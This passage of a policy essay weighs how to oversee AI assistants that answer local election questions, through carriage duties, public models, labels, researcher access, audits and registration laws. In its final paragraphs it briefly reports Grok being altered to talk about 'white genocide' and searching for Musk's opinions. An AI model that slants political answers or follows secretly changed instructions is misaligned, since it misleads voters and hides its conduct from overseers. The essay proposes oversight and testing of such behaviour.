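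American stations could demand carriage under the must-carry rules if a cable company would not pay them, but British publishers have no such fallback. A national newspaper that withholds its articles might get a better offer from Google. If the voter's local paper did the same, Google would probably manage without it, and the assistant would lose the page reporting that the library was staying open.

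A carriage duty for assistants would complete the bargain, but an answer has room for only a few links. Must-carry rules cap the duty at a third of a cable system's channels, which would be one link in an answer with three. If eight local outlets qualified and took turns, each would appear in one of every eight answers, and few readers click on links.

Requiring assistants to include a publisher's reporting in the answer itself would bring that reporting to more people. Unlike must-carry rules for cable companies, it would also dictate what the AI company writes, as Florida's right-of-reply law did to newspapers. The German finding that an answer is the company's own content would make such a requirement harder to defend in an American court.

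The most practical version of the duty would require an assistant to let every qualifying local outlet compete for a place in its answers, without excluding any for commercial or political reasons, and to show a separate list of local links beside those answers. The voter would then see her paper's name, and the assistant would be more likely to find the report about the library, though it would not have to use the report.

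Deciding who qualifies is harder. A station qualified for must-carry if it had a full-power transmitter, which was expensive to build, but anyone can now fill a website with machine-written local news in an afternoon. A test that excluded such sites would have to look at staff, corrections or press council membership, and publishers in Britain already object to that kind of official recognition.

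### A public assistant

A government could instead provide an assistant itself. Switzerland's Apertus may be the most advanced public model in Europe. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the Swiss national supercomputing centre in September 2025. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and published the model, its training methods and the means to reconstruct its data. They left out text from websites that had blocked AI companies' web crawlers, including text from before the block. Apertus is a model for others to build on and does not search the web, so on its own it could not tell the voter who was standing this year.

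Apertus's funding and appointments resemble a public broadcaster's. The Swiss government appoints both universities' presidents, and parliament sets their budgets for four years at a time. Viewers who find Swiss public television biased can complain to an independent authority, but nobody has the job of judging whether Apertus answers fairly. The developers shaped its replies on controversial subjects with a charter of principles based on Swiss constitutional values, so whoever writes the next charter will have more influence over those replies than any minister has over the evening news.

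A governing party could take control of a public assistant more quickly than of a broadcaster. Law and Justice needed new laws and new staff to take over TVP, but a manager could change an assistant's instructions in minutes without dismissing anyone. Publishing the model offers some protection that broadcasting never had, because anyone can keep an old copy, put the same questions to the old and new versions, and show what has changed. This comparison would not reveal changes to the instructions and search software of the service people use, so a public assistant would have to publish those too, every time they changed.

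The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have long argued for publicly built AI models as an alternative to private ones. They are right that a public model could serve users whom companies neglect. But it will need to attract users, and unlike the early BBC, it would have to compete from the start with products that people already like and that companies with bigger budgets keep improving.

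Public broadcasters can start with the reporting they already have. The EBU has built Neo, a chat tool that answers questions using its members' news articles. Broadcasters' existing governing bodies could oversee a service of this kind, with their current strengths and faults. The service would also have the same gaps in coverage as the broadcaster. If the broadcaster had no reporter in the voter's town, its assistant would have no information about the library.

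Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which a federal agency has run since 2002, is the nearest existing public service to an AI assistant for elections, though it contains no AI. Users react to a list of political statements and see how their opinions match answers the parties wrote themselves. In May 2019, six days before the European election, a court in Cologne barred it after the small party Volt sued. The court's reason was that users could compare no more than eight parties at once, which put little-known ones at a disadvantage. The agency settled with Volt within days and later let users compare all the parties. An independent candidate whom a public assistant left out could also sue, because a state body has to treat candidates equally and a private company generally doesn't.

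For the council election, the most useful public provision might be data. Britain has no single official list of candidates in local elections. Each council publishes its own, and volunteers at Democracy Club, a non-profit group, type them into one database. If councils had to publish their lists in a common format, with a short statement from each candidate, any assistant could list all five and what they had promised. This would cost little, and it would be much harder for a government to slant a list of names than an assistant's answers.

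### Labels

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated text, images and sound so that software can detect them. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May to give systems already on the market until December 2 to add the machine-readable marks.

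The voter knows that she is using an AI assistant, so labelling the answer as AI-generated doesn't help her notice the missing candidates. A label would be more useful if somebody copied the answer into a leaflet or onto a local website, where readers might not know that it came from an AI.

In Germany, it matters who enforces the labels for the same reason it matters who supervises broadcasters. The Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz, the office of that state's premier, collected the views of private broadcasters' associations, which wanted the state media authorities to handle media questions. One association praised this arrangement because those authorities keep their distance from the state. A label can hardly harm a speaker, but an official who decides whether a newsroom has really reviewed a text may have to ask how its editors work.

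### Researchers and auditors

The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data about the risks of very large services. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes one of the first requests, which the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch made to Google. Among other things, the group asked how many people still visit websites after a search. Outsiders can't learn this by questioning the assistant, and Google has said that studies finding fewer clicks are flawed but has not released figures that show otherwise. OpenAI will have to answer similar requests once its duties begin.

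Other checks need no permission, as the tests by the EBU and Full Fact showed. Asking an assistant the library question in 500 towns would show whether it regularly leaves out independents, which a voter or candidate couldn't tell from one answer. Broadcasters are good at this work because their reporters know the right answers. But broadcasters also compete with the assistants, so they should publish their questions and grades and let someone else choose some of the towns.

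Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) uses the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to argue for a different order. It recommends that an independent expert agency first make companies open essential resources, such as models and computing power, to others on fair terms, and only then turn to audits and accountability, since nobody can audit a system they can't see or test. The essay acknowledges that the 1996 act ended in concentration. Its order seems wrong for assistants, because Full Fact needed no new law to test chatbots, and voters shouldn't have to wait for a competitive market to get an accurate list of candidates. The proposed agency would also need a safeguard against what happened to the FCC, which the essay takes as its model.

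Companies can set up their own checks too. Facebook, now Meta, put $130 million into a trust in 2019 for an Oversight Board, whose outside members began taking cases in 2020. Users can appeal to the board when Meta removes or keeps a post. Meta has promised to obey the board's ruling on the post, but the board's wider recommendations aren't binding. In 2023 the board ordered the removal of a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta took down the video but did not suspend the accounts. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board criticised its haste.

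The trust protects the board's budget from a sudden cut better than publishers' contracts protect IPSO's. But Meta decides what the board may review and keeps the biggest decisions outside its remit. A similar board for AI assistants would also miss wrongs that the victims don't know about, as IPSO's predecessor missed phone hacking. A user can appeal when a post disappears, but the two independents would never learn that an assistant had left them out of a private answer. The board would therefore need the power to run its own tests, and the company would have to agree in advance to publish the results.

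### Registration without a licence

New York and Illinois have laws for the largest AI developers that don't concern political answers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop the most advanced models must publish a safety framework describing how they test for and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

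Neither law would change the answer about the library, which is their advantage over broadcast licences. An official in New York can establish whether a company published its framework and reported an incident on time without considering the company's politics. The penalty is a fine, so a company that criticises the governor doesn't have to worry about losing a licence at renewal.

Industry can still capture these laws. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could remove much of that incentive by assigning auditors at the developers' expense. Paperwork may also help large companies by keeping smaller rivals out, which is why the revenue threshold matters. The federal government may try to stop the laws altogether, since Trump's December 2025 order targets state AI rules.

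The same method could cover political information without anyone grading answers. A company would publish its assistant's instructions, report any unauthorised change within 72 hours, and pay for a yearly audit to check whether the published instructions were the ones in use. xAI would have had to report the change that made Grok talk about "white genocide". The audit would have missed Grok's searches for Musk's opinions, so outsiders would still have to test assistants by asking them questions. Because the audit would not judge any answers, an attorney general who disliked a chatbot's ranking of presidents would find little in it to use against the company.
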